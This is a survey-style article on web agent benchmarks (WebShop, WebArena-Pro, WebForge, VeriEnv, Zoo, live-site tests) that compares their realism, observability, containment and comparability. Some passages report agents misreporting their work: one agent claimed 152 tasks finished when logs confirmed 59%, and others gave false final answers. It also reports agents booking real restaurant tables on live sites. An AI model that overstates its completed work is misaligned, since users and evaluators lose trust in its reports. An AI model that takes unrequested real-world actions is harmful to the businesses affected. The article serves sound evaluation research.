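# Shared web agent benchmarks: realistic websites, observable runs and secure experiments

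## Web agent benchmarks and what a shared one must provide

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by operating a web browser. It opens pages, fills in forms, clicks buttons and reports back. It relies on a model, usually a large language model, that takes in text and images and outputs text. The model cannot click anything by itself, so it works inside a harness, which is software that passes it a description of the current page, keeps track of earlier steps and turns its output into mouse clicks and keystrokes. A web agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with websites to do them on and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

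Researchers have built many web agent benchmarks, most with their own code. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) wrote that this had split the field into silos with incompatible software, making it hard to compare agents fairly. A benchmark shared by many laboratories could fix this. It would also have to keep agents away from websites whose owners never agreed to be part of an experiment, and produce scores that developers cannot raise by knowing the test.

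### One purchase, step by step

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a mock online shop from 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon and paid crowdworkers to write shopping instructions for it. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, with "puffy soles" and a "price less than 90 dollars".

The benchmark's own program, the runner, opens the shop's search page and starts the agent. The harness then reads the page and passes it to the model with the instruction. It can send the page as the document object model (DOM), the accessibility tree or a screenshot. The DOM is the tree of all the page's elements, and the accessibility tree is a shorter version that keeps the elements relevant to a user. The model returns an action, such as a search for waterproof sneakers. The harness carries out the search, the shop sends back a page of results, and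 the cycle starts again. Over the next few steps, the model might open a product, choose the colour, check the sole on the detail page, and go back to the results because the shoe costs 110 dollars.

Benchmarks differ in how they turn a model's written action into a click. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), each element on the page can carry a number. If the page description lists element 1582 as "Add to Cart", the model writes "click [1582]" and the software clicks that button. When a click fails, for instance because a menu covers the button, BrowserGym, the common interface by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, adds the browser's error message to the next page description so the model can try to correct itself.

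In WebShop the run ends when the agent presses "Buy". The evaluator, which is the code that decides whether the run succeeded, compares the purchase with the instruction and computes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = k \cdot \frac{m_a + m_o + p}{n_a + n_o + 1}$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_o$ are the numbers of attributes and options in the instruction, and $m_a$ and $m_o$ count how many of them the purchased product has. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is at or below the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $k$ lowers the reward for a product of the wrong kind, such as plant-based meat in place of butter. The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole) and one option (the colour). An agent that bought a perfectly matching pair for 95 dollars would get three points out of four, a reward of 0.75. The run would count as a failure because success requires a reward of exactly 1. A matching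 pair at exactly 90 dollars would pass, although the limit in the instruction is "less than" 90 dollars.

The evaluator has to work independently of the agent's own report. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock sites that log every meaningful event, such as an item going into a basket or a user picking a city, and compares the log with the agent's own signal that it has finished. With one combination of model and harness, the agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but the log contained the required events for only 59% of them. The gap varied with the harness, which is one reason the leaderboard ranks pairs of model and harness rather than models alone.

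### The formal description

Zhou and colleagues describe a web agent's environment as a tuple, $\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the websites can be in, including the contents of their databases. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent can take, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations it can receive. The websites' code determines the transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \rightarrow \mathcal{S}$, which gives the next state for each state and action.

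A task starts from an intent $i$, such as the shopping instruction. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on $i$, the current observation $o_t$, and all earlier actions and observations. The action leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and observation $o_{t+1}$. After the last step $T$, a reward function $r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T)$ scores the run from the complete sequence of actions and states. The function checks that the order exists if the intent was to place one, or checks the agent's answer if the intent was a question.

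The reward depends on states, but the agent sees only observations. An evaluator may therefore check the shop's database while the agent sees only the page. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues hide the list of product attributes from the agent and use it for scoring. The reward also covers the whole run, so an evaluator could in principle penalize an agent that bought the wrong shoes, cancelled the order and then bought the right ones. WebShop's narrower formula scores only the final purchase.

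Zhou and colleagues also assume that $\mathcal{T}$ is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. An experimenter can make this roughly true by hosting the website herself and resetting it to a known starting state before each run. The assumption fails on a public website because the state can change without any action by the agent, such as when another customer buys the last pair or the shop raises the price overnight.

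### Realism, observability, containment and comparability

A test website can be realistic in how it looks or in how it works. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) saved pages from 137 public websites. The saved pages look like the originals because they are copies, but they do not work like them. If the agent takes an action that nobody recorded in advance, the task fails at once, even if that action would have led to the goal by another route. The mock sites of Emelyanov and colleagues look less like real ones, with no brand names, neutral addresses and substitute photographs, but their baskets, date pickers and seat bookings respond.

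A realistic site can also be tidier than the real web. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that WebArena and similar environments overstate how robust agents are because they have no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this, at least for pop-ups. Adding pop-ups to ten generated websites lowered all eight models' pass rates on intermediate checks, by between 4.5 and 15.7 percentage points, while human testers stayed at 100%.

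Functional realism is the degree to which a test website behaves like a real one, with working accounts, forms, searches and lasting effects. An order placed at step five, for example, should appear in the order history at step nine. For the sneaker task, this matters more than how the shop looks, because an agent can check its total only if the basket adds up correctly. Neither functional realism nor controlled observability appears to have a settled definition in the field, so the definitions of both used here are working ones.

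Controlled observability concerns what the experimenter can record about a run. The recording should be complete, work the same way for every agent, and not affect the agent's behaviour. It is distinct from the agent's observations, the $\mathcal{O}$ of the formal description, which are almost always what papers mean by "observation". The two can vary independently. Emelyanov and colleagues tested some agents that received only screenshots and others that received only text from the DOM, and kept the same event log for all of them. In WebShop, human shoppers used ordinary web pages, while models used a stripped-down text version. Both were scored by the same rule, but the difference in observations makes a direct comparison of their scores less convincing.

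Containment is the set of measures that keep an agent's actions from reaching systems outside the experiment. With good containment, the agent can press "Buy" without placing a real order.

Comparability, finally, means that readers can compare results from different teams, because the teams used the same tasks, starting states and scoring and stated whatever else differed. Even a small difference can spoil the comparison. Zhou and colleagues at first told the models to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When they deleted that instruction, its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41% on the same websites and with the same evaluator. Two laboratories whose prompts differed only in this instruction would have published different scores for GPT-4, and readers might have attributed the difference to the model.

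### From World of Bits to live websites

Web agent benchmarks have faced the problem of making the web repeatable from the start. For *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had crowdworkers write tasks as questions and demonstrate the answers on real websites with keyboard and mouse. They stored the web traffic so that agents could later practise on an offline approximation of each site. The same project produced MiniWoB, a set of small artificial pages for exercises such as pressing the right button or filling in a form. An extended version, MiniWoB++, followed in 2018. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the developers of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent codenamed its computer-use part "World of Bits 2". WebShop introduced longer tasks in 2022, with a product search and several kinds of page, but still in a single shop. Its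 best model succeeded on 29% of the instructions and human experts on 59%. A simple rule that typed the instruction into the search box and bought the first result succeeded on 9.6%.

Mind2Web (2023) widened the range to 2,350 tasks, on pages that held 1,135 elements on average, against 28 in MiniWoB++, but it remained a dataset of recorded sessions in which a model had to predict the next human action. After that, developers either hosted working websites themselves, as Zhou and colleagues did for the 812 tasks of WebArena, or sent agents to public websites, as in WebVoyager (2024), which used 15 of them. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) now distinguishes offline, self-hosted, remotely hosted and live benchmarks, and gives WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software, as an example of remote hosting. These terms are not used consistently. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe WebArena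 as a test on "live websites", although Zhou and colleagues hosted their own sites to avoid live ones. The early scores are out of date. GPT-4 scored 14.41% on WebArena in 2023, against 78.24% for humans. In 2026 Yuan and colleagues measured 75.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, but on their own tasks, so the result does not measure progress on WebArena. The early environments have stayed in use longer. *Model What Matters* (2026) still uses WebShop for training and testing, with requests such as a waterproof blue backpack under 50 dollars.

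### Where the requirements conflict

A live website is fully realistic, but the experimenter cannot inspect its database. She must infer from what the browser shows whether, for example, an order went through, often with a second language model as judge. *TimeWarp* (2026) lists further problems: content updates that the experimenter cannot control, reference answers that become unreliable as the underlying data change, and CAPTCHAs and other barriers to automated visitors; some tasks expire altogether. Bai and colleagues add that when an agent fails under such conditions, it is hard to tell a mistake in perception or planning from a page that loaded late.

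Live websites are also unsafe to act on. An agent that completes the sneaker task in a real shop spends real money and places an order that the shop has to fill. Deng and colleagues named financial transactions among the sensitive actions that developers would have to manage before deployment, and the same caution applies to a test. An experimenter can stop the agent just before the purchase, but that leaves the purchase itself untested.

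A replica, a website that stands in for a public one, has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. The experimenter can read the database, reset the shop and let the agent place a thousand orders without affecting a real seller. But somebody has to build the replica, and whatever the builder leaves out is missing from the test. Yuan and colleagues describe a trilemma of realism, reproducibility and scalability, and they claim to have resolved it by having AI systems generate the websites, including pop-ups. That claim goes too far, because their sites are static files without a server. The shopping cart is kept in the browser's own storage, so an order never reaches a seller's account or another user's screen. The sites therefore have weak functional realism, even with pop-ups on the page. The trilemma also omits harm to outsiders, as does the trade-off between verifiability and scale with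 which Emelyanov and colleagues begin.

To produce comparable results, laboratories also need the same tasks, websites and scoring code, but publishing these can compromise the test. Developers can tune an agent to them, the tasks and answers can end up in a model's training data, and an agent with access to the files might read the solution during the run. Emelyanov and colleagues removed brand names partly because a model may have memorised how a well-known platform works, and Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data from which an agent could read off the answer. Keeping the whole test secret would protect it better, but then other laboratories could not rerun it or check its scoring.

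## How test websites are built and what they leave out

When a customer presses "Buy" in a real online shop, the shop's server writes the order to a database, a payment company approves or refuses the card, and a mail server delivers a confirmation. An employee opens the order on their own screen, and an analytics company may record the sale. A test website reproduces only part of this chain. How much it reproduces depends on where the builder gets the code and where the site keeps its data. Researchers have built test sites by running existing open-source software, copying well-known sites by hand, having language models write the sites, or linking several services on a private network.

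### Open-source applications filled with data

Many organisations run their shops, forums and help desks on open-source software, which anyone may download and run. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena from such software. They chose four kinds of site after going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories: online shopping, discussion forums, software development and content management, which includes the back office of an online shop. They set up one application for each and filled it with data sampled from real websites. They also added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, English Wikipedia and some user manuals. According to *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the shop runs on Magento, the forum on Postmill and the development site on GitLab. The applications come in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it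 needs, so another laboratory can start the same version with the same data.

Because the applications are real, most clicks have the effects a user would expect. Magento, for example, writes an order to a database and later shows it in the order history. Some of the 812 tasks involve several sites. In one, the agent has to plan a route through Pittsburgh's art museums by looking them up on Wikipedia, finding them on the map and writing the route into a file on the development site.

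With one application per category, however, an agent could do well at "online shopping" just by learning Magento's menus. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses more applications, with 300 tasks across 20 of them. Two store files, for instance, but differ in their folders, permissions and page structure.

Real software also has pitfalls that benchmark designers didn't have to create. In one WebArena-Pro task, the agent had to create a sales order in ERPNext, a business management program. It collected the details from two other applications and filled in the form, but ran out of steps with the order still marked "Not Saved". On a simplified copy that saved every form automatically, the same run might have counted as a success.

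Suitable open-source software seems to run out quickly. Only nine of the 20 applications in WebArena-Pro are adapted from existing open-source programs. Kerboua and colleagues developed the other eleven with AI assistance and human review, including both travel sites and the stand-ins for Spotify, YouTube and X. According to Kerboua and colleagues, each application reproduces the workflow of the well-known site it imitates but may not have the same data or features.

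The test websites also have no other people using them. One task asks the agent to send Mike a message recommending a rock song for someone going through a break-up. Mike is an account in the database, and the task ends once the account receives the message, so the test doesn't measure how the agent would handle a reply. The websites have logins, but the benchmark fills them in before the agent starts.

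The 20 containers take up about 45 gigabytes compressed, two thirds of which is video for the YouTube-like site. Running all 300 tasks cost 166 dollars in model fees for GPT 6.1 Sol and 386 dollars for Claude Opus 5.5, excluding hosting. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the work on TheAgentCompany, a simulated firm with 175 tasks, took about 3,000 person-hours, or roughly 17 per task.

GPT 6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 had the best results on WebArena-Pro, each solving 62.3% of the tasks. GPT 6.1 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, both harnesses designed for programming. The harness made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 29.3% of the tasks in a standard browser harness and 48.0% in OpenCode, another programming harness. An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* gave the best score as 37.0%, also for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a score from this benchmark is hard to interpret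 without knowing the version and the harness. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, because the benchmark excludes every candidate task that a language model agent solved at the first attempt. On a separate set of 100 easier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in the standard harness.

### Hand-built copies with their state in the browser

A test website can be a programmed copy of a particular consumer site. REAL, a 2025 benchmark, includes copies of 11 well-known websites and 112 tasks for them. Like WebForge's sites, the copies keep their state in the browser's local storage.

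Runs are easy to inspect. When the agent marks a task as complete, the benchmark saves the changes to local storage. For tasks that require an action, a program compares the storage before and after the run. For tasks that require an answer, a language model grades the answer against a list of criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in the original tests, solving 46 of the 112 tasks (41.07%), and GPT-4o solved 14.29%, but both models are long out of date.

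The copies can look and respond much like the originals, and a laboratory can run them without a database server. But they also have no second party who could read a message or refuse an order. A login page can compare the password with a value in the browser, but no server controls access.

A programmer can simulate some of this, for example with a reply that appears ten seconds after the agent's message, but she has to think of each event and write it herself. ERPNext already contains years of other people's decisions, including the unsaved order. Every function in a hand-built copy takes time to build, and the builder has to update the copy when the original changes.

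### Static sites written by AI

WebForge, the system by Yuan and colleagues, uses four AI agents that work one after another to build its test websites. One example task involves booking a wedding venue.

The planning agent writes the task and a design for the website. It uses Gemini 3 Pro, set to produce more varied output, to write a first draft and Claude 4.5 Opus to revise it carefully. In the example, a user wants to book Grand Estate Gardens for 80 guests in May 2026, on a day when the rental is cheap and the white roses are in full bloom. The revision added a preference for a Saturday, which left 16 May as the only suitable date, and a 10% service fee that the site mentions on only one page. The correct total is $11,440.

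The generating agent then looked at three real wedding websites for layout and tone, and wrote eight pages with images, a script and a data file. It used a program to draw the price calendar and the bloom chart so that they would contain exactly the dates the answer depends on.

The refining agent checked the site against a list of rules. Menu links such as "Blog" led nowhere, so it wrote ten more pages. It also added a cookie banner and a pop-up offering a private tour. Finally, the validating agent opened the site in a browser and tried to carry out the solution. The attempt took 24 steps and about six minutes.

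Of the 1,260 tasks that WebForge generated, 934 (74.1%) passed validation. In tests on a smaller set of 210 tasks, removing the plan revision lowered the pass rate to 59.5%, and also removing the refining agent lowered it to 51.4%. WebForge tested 14 combinations of model and input on the finished benchmark, and the weakest solved 12.7% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, but it had also drafted the tasks, and it is unknown whether that helped it.

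### Does WebForge resolve the trilemma?

Yuan and colleagues claim to combine realism, reproducibility and scale, and their claim is strongest on scale. No person has to write or label anything, and a laboratory can run a site by opening a file. However, validation removed the largest share of candidate tasks from shopping, booking and other consumer transactions, where a website has to do the most. Of these tasks, 63.9% passed, compared with 88.9% of those about finding information.

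The sites are also largely reproducible, since their files will stay the same. One exception is the private-tour pop-up, which opens after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so the same agent may encounter it at different steps in different runs. A fixed delay would only partly help, because a slow model would still be at an earlier step than a fast one when the pop-up opened.

The claim fails on realism. Any search on the wedding site that does not match Grand Estate Gardens brings up the same five venues, four of which lead to a page that reads "Content Unavailable". The booking form is also limited. A script compares the entries with the task's conditions and returns one of five confirmation codes. Only one code is correct, and the others stand for errors such as the wrong catering or number of guests. The codes help show what an agent got wrong, but a real venue would also confirm a booking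 for a Tuesday and then show that Tuesday as taken to the next customer.

Some of the refinements made the site less like real websites. The first version showed error messages in the browser's own alert boxes, as some real sites do. The refining agent replaced them with text on the page because many automation programs cannot close an alert box. As a result, the revised site does not test whether an agent can handle alert boxes.

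Validation cannot make up for this, because it only shows that an agent that already knows the solution can reach the expected answer, and that can be true of a very unrealistic site. In the wedding example, the form changed the typed date to one in the year 516, and the site quoted a rental price of $0 but still let the validating agent continue to the review page. The agent noticed the error because it knew what the total should be, so it went back and typed the date differently, and the task passed. An agent under test would not have known the total. Of the 934 tasks that passed validation, 107 were not solved by any of the 14 combinations of model and input, including 15 from the easiest level. Some of these may be hard and others may be faulty, and validation does not show which are which.

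The best evidence would be a comparison of the same agents' performance on WebForge and on live websites. Yuan and colleagues leave a formal comparison outside the scope of their work. They point instead to a benchmark by the company Browser Use, which ranked Gemini 3 Pro above Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude above GPT-5, much as WebForge did. This is weak support because WebForge tested GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5, and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Stronger models also tend to do better on most tests.

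WebForge is a cheap source of repeatable browsing tasks that require reading charts and following long instructions. The paper states that static sites cannot faithfully reproduce live prices, several users editing the same document, or data that must persist on a server.

### Cloned sites with a server and a database

AI can also write the server. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system that clones real websites for agents to practice on. VeriEnv is designed for training agents, but its sites could also be used to compare them.

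VeriEnv gives screenshots of a real site to a coding agent, a language model (here GPT-5.2) that can write and run programs. The agent writes the pages, the server software and a database, then opens the site in a browser, tries its functions and fixes the bugs it finds. It also writes a Python interface that lets a checking program query the database without going through the pages.

A language model uses this interface to create tasks and checks for them. One task asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and its monthly price. The checking program sends the same search directly to the clone, gets "Reed-Hill Apartments" as the first result, and looks for that name in the agent's answer. For a task that changes data, a check can inspect the database after the run.

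One clone cost 3.60 dollars and took 83.5 minutes on average, including debugging and about 50 tasks. This is far cheaper than TheAgentCompany, which took roughly 17 hours of human work per task. But Chae and colleagues count 39 failures among 136 websites, often because the coding agent had left out the script that starts the server or because no usable tasks came out. That leaves 97, the number they used for training, although elsewhere they mention 149 constructed sites.

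Four graduate students checked a sample of the clones that ran. They rated the appearance at 4.7 out of 5. Navigation and forms always worked, login worked in 95% of cases and search in 81%. The search failures matter because many web tasks begin with a search. The students could carry out 90% of the tasks as described, but only 76% of the automatic checks gave the right result. The most common cause of wrong results was that resetting the database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Rerunning the checking program after a reset can correct this.

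Screenshots also reveal little about how a server should behave. They show a discount field, for example, but not which codes the shop accepts or what happens when two discounts conflict. The coding agent has to guess these rules, and an evaluator that relies on the clone's database will treat the guesses as correct.

Other gaps are deliberate. Chae and colleagues left payment, authentication and personal data out of the Python interface and cut the clones off from the internet. They also advise others to limit how faithfully a clone reproduces sensitive procedures, because a faithful copy could help someone train agents for account abuse or mass scraping. These limits make the clones safer but less realistic, since an agent that has only practised on a simplified payment page has had no practice at completing a real payment.

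One suggestion for sites full of videos or documents is to use dummy files, but this would remove tasks that depend on the content of a recording. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 48.8% of 43 such tasks in WebArena-Pro when it could use the recordings and 14.0% when it could not.

Training on the clones helped on other sites. The small model Qwen3-4B rose from 7.88% to 13.94% on WebArena-Lite, a shorter version of WebArena, and from 13.18% to 20.45% on 220 tasks on live websites, though its score on the hardest live tasks fell from 11.63% to 6.98%. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 11.36% to 24.55% on the live sites. Training it on a collection of existing agent data instead brought it to 24.09%, which the paper attributes to overlap between that data and the test. These results suggest that an agent can learn something on a clone that carries over to a live site, but they do not establish that a score on a clone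 predicts a score on the original, which a benchmark would need.

Other recent systems start from richer information than screenshots. *WebAnything* (2026) takes a site's web address and rebuilds the site from the structure, files and behaviour that a browser can observe, with no manual work for each site. This captures how the site responds as well as how it looks, but rules that exist only on the server stay hidden.

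*AutoWebWorld* (2026) begins with a finite state machine, a diagram of all the states a site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. Coding agents build the website from the diagram, and a search through the diagram lists the possible routes to a goal. The builder therefore knows what counts as success before the site exists. But the site can only do what the diagram contains, and much of the difficulty of real websites comes from states that nobody planned.

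It is also unclear whether many shallow sites are better than a few deep ones. *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses six deep environments, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, each with its own database and coherent data. They cover tasks behind a login and tasks with irreversible effects, which an agent cannot safely practise on live sites. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses 500 generated websites and aims to measure how much the broken ones affect training. It compares the same small agent trained on unchecked sites, on sites that passed simple rules and on sites that passed a fuller verification. This tests functional quality more directly than asking people how realistic a site looks.

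### Several services on one private network

In WebArena-Pro, 96 of the 300 tasks involve more than one application. These tasks are harder, and GPT 6.1 Sol scored 52.1% on them compared with 67.2% on single-site tasks. The agent might read a support ticket in one application and write a summary in another, carrying the information itself. But on the real web, sites also exchange data without the user, for instance when a shop sends an email or lets a customer log in with an account from another company.

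In *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues present Zoo, an environment that puts email, identity management, online shops, collaboration tools and web analytics on a single simulated network. Identity management establishes who a user is, often for several websites at once. Two of the four authors work at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

Signing up for a shop is a simple example of what such a network makes possible. The agent fills in the form, and the shop creates an unconfirmed account and sends a message to the mail server. The agent then has to open its mailbox, find the message and follow the link. When it does, the shop marks the account as confirmed. A static site could display "Please check your email", but it would have no mailbox. A collection of separate applications may include a mailbox, but the shop's message will only arrive if somebody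 has connected the two.

*From the Wild Web to the Zoo* describes an experimenter with full access to the back-end state of these services. If a sign-up fails, she can check whether the shop never sent the message or the agent never opened it. Each service keeps its own records, so adding services makes the environment both more realistic and easier to observe.

The connections also make the environment harder to maintain. All the services have to return to their starting state together, or a new run might begin with an empty shop and a mailbox full of old confirmations. Zoo supports this kind of repeatable restart. The evaluations built on it so far are proofs of concept for capability and security testing, and an earlier version was presented as work in progress. Zoo is therefore more useful as evidence that a connected test web is feasible than as a source of scores for comparing agents.

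A test website on a private network lacks the outside people and companies that a real site deals with. The experimenter can add a mock bank, but she has to decide when it refuses a card. She can also create a second customer, but a person or another program has to act as that customer during the run.

### Which functions each kind of site provides

The table compares five functions. "Imitated" means that a page can behave as if the function worked, although no separate server or company provides it. Some entries, especially those for REAL and Zoo, are inferred from how the sites work rather than from a test of the function.

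| Function | Open-source applications (WebArena, WebArena-Pro) | Hand-built copies (REAL) | AI-written sites (WebForge, VeriEnv) | Connected services (Zoo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Real, but WebArena-Pro logs the agent in before the task | Imitated in the browser | WebForge: imitated in the browser. VeriEnv: real, worked in 95% of human checks | Real, with a separate identity service |
| Payment | The shop can record an order, but no money moves | Imitated | WebForge: imitated. VeriEnv: left out of the checking interface | Shops exist, but a bank needs a mock service |
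| Email confirmation | WebArena-Pro has working email, but its user accounts already exist | Imitated at most | WebForge: imitated at most. VeriEnv: no outside email, because the clones are offline | Possible, because shops and email share a network |
| Other users | Stored accounts and messages; the software allows several users, but somebody has to play them | Stored data or scripted replies | WebForge: stored data or scripted replies. VeriEnv: a shared database could support them | Shared servers could support them, but somebody has to play them |
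| Third-party content | Mostly absent | Imitated at most | WebForge: mock advertising pop-ups and cookie banners. VeriEnv: no live outside content | An analytics service, but no real outside companies |

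## Live websites and how well replicas stand in for them

An agent looking for a hotel on Booking.com has to use a site that no experimenter has simplified, whereas a replica has only the difficulties that its builder noticed and decided to copy. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) lists features common on live websites and rare on test sites, such as elaborate date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, and frames with content from other sites. Some live pages draw their controls as graphics outside the DOM, so an agent that reads only the DOM cannot find them. A live site also has its full catalogue, current prices and real defences against bots.

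Experimenters who use live websites give up control over them. A site can behave differently depending on the day, the country the agent connects from and whether the site identifies it as a bot. Completing some tasks would also have real consequences.

### Regions and bot blocking

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran the same GPT-3.5-based agent on 104 live tasks from servers in three countries. The agent solved 16.5% of the tasks from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The American figure comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the lower British score is probably not due to chance. Singapore's lead is weaker evidence that location matters, because switching from Chrome to Firefox in the United States raised the score to 20.2%.

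The cause of the British result is unclear, but Akkil and colleagues describe several ways location can matter. ESPN shows or hides whole sports on its home page depending on where the visitor is, Amazon changes the language, and sites in the European Union have to show cookie banners.

A replica removes this variation by fixing one version of the site. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a system for cloning websites, a coding agent records the time, region, time zone and window size of each capture, then freezes the clone's database so that every later run starts from the same version. But the score applies only to that version, so a snapshot of the American site would not reveal a problem that occurs only in Britain.

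Bot blocking is harder to handle. A site may show a CAPTCHA on one visit and not on the next, or turn an agent away before the task has begun. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) excluded websites with strong bot protection from its live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the CAPTCHA if the task depends on that site. Both rules make comparisons fairer, but the resulting scores leave out failures caused by blocking.

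*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that without such rules, a failure on a live site can come from the agent's own limits or from the site, which may block an action or leave out information. The experimenter can sometimes tell which. An agent that cannot close a pop-up has failed because of its own limits, while one that needs an email confirmation but has no mailbox lacks a necessary tool. If a site blocks an agent after a series of odd clicks, either the agent or the site could be the cause.

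### Tasks that would buy, post or book for real

*The Current State of Browser Agents* (Wu and Marshall, 2025) distinguishes read tasks, which only gather information, from write tasks, which change something on the site. Wu and Marshall's company, Halluminate, builds environments for training agents. Its benchmark, WebBench, has more than 5,000 read and write tasks on nearly 500 live websites.

The best agent working alone completed about 80% of the read tasks. On write tasks, the results of agents working alone dropped by 50% or more, while those of OpenAI's browser agent Operator, supervised by a person, dropped by only about 10%. It is unclear whether these are relative drops or percentage points. Write tasks can take nearly three times as many steps and often require a login. One agent that had to submit a recipe to Allrecipes went through two login steps, then failed on a form that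 kept adding fields. The agents are from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the obstacles come from the websites themselves.

Some successful runs also caused trouble. Agents booked real tables at restaurants, and Wu and Marshall had to cancel the reservations. An agent's comment on a Medium article became the most-liked comment there.

Most live benchmarks avoid such effects by leaving out the tasks that cause them. Pan and colleagues excluded logins, personal information and irreversible actions. Akkil and colleagues changed an instruction to "book" a hotel near the Louvre into one to "find" it. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore mainly evidence that an agent can search, filter and read.

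*ClawBench* (2026) has agents fill in forms on live websites and intercepts the final, irreversible request before it reaches the site. For the sneaker purchase, the agent could choose the shoes, enter an address and press "Buy", and the evaluator could inspect the order that the browser tried to send. Because the shop would never receive the order, the test could not show how the agent reacts when the card is refused or the last pair has just sold out. A replica with a working server can test this, but only under rules that its builder made up.

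### How quickly tasks expire

Two studies tested whether tasks from Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of recorded sessions, still worked on the live web. Their main figures, 12% after one year and 47% after two, are measures of different things.

Pan and colleagues first set aside tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, which are the most likely to expire. About a year after Mind2Web's release, they tried 780 of the remaining tasks on the live websites. Of these, 96 (12%) no longer worked because the site's content or operation had changed. They dropped another 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or they could not define clear checkpoints for scoring, which left 542.

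Xue and colleagues randomly sampled 650 tasks about a year later and reported that 47% were either invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. They do not separate impossible tasks from those that could still be done by a different route, so the share that expired is unknown. If a shoe shop moves its size filter to another menu, for example, the recorded clicks no longer work, but a user can still find the shoes. Yuan and colleagues therefore overstate the finding in the WebForge paper when they write that nearly half of the tasks had become outdated within two years.

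A smaller check by Pan and colleagues suggests that tasks' solutions change at least as often as tasks expire. Within three months, 7 of their 542 tasks expired and the recorded solutions of another 11 changed. At this rate, about 13% of the tasks would need attention every year. Repairing a task took about half as much human work as originally annotating it.

Even this much maintenance would not make live websites suitable for some tasks. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tests tedious work such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages. It uses the WebArena sites because product listings and review counts on live websites change too often for such tasks to have fixed correct answers.

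Live benchmarks also need a rule for handling expired tasks. Xue and colleagues promise to replace them with new tasks of similar difficulty, as do Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) for *WebRetriever*, which has 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. This keeps the benchmark at full size, but an agent tested last year has no result on the new tasks. Akkil and colleagues prefer to remove expired tasks and recalculate all earlier scores without them. The old and new scores then cover the same tasks, but the benchmark shrinks every year, and the tasks that remain are those on the most stable websites.

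### Agents that scored 90% on WebVoyager

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced an agent and a live benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. The agent solved 59.1% of them. By early 2025, several developers were reporting close to 90% on the benchmark. Xue and colleagues doubted that web agents had become so good and tested six of them on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any disagreements.

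Agents scored much lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. Browser Use's agent fell from a reported 89% to 30.0%, Emergence AI's Agent-E from 73.2% to 28.0%, and Operator from 87% to 61.3%. Operator solved about twice as many Online-Mind2Web tasks as Browser Use's agent, despite scoring slightly lower on WebVoyager.

One reason is that many WebVoyager tasks require hardly any browsing. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the website further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also often scored agents too highly because it accepted false claims in their final answers.

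The drop does not show how much either cause contributed, because Online-Mind2Web has different tasks and more websites, people scored the runs, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search. They also write that many recent agents did worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 that scored 30.7%. But the three agents below it trailed by only two to eight tasks out of 300, so the evidence suggests that they are no better than SeeAct, but not that they are worse.

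Testing on a broad range of live sites can reveal mistakes that might not show up on a small replica. More than half of Operator's mistakes (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as setting a wrong price range or missing a required filter. On a replica with five products, an agent could find the right one without filtering.

These results are also from early 2025. In runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), SeeAct reached 42.3% on the same benchmark with GPT-5, which is now an old model.

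### The Emergence WebVoyager audit

Akkil and colleagues examined WebVoyager. Two annotators independently reviewed all 643 tasks, and the team compared how developers had run them in earlier evaluations. They found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how people run, score and report them.

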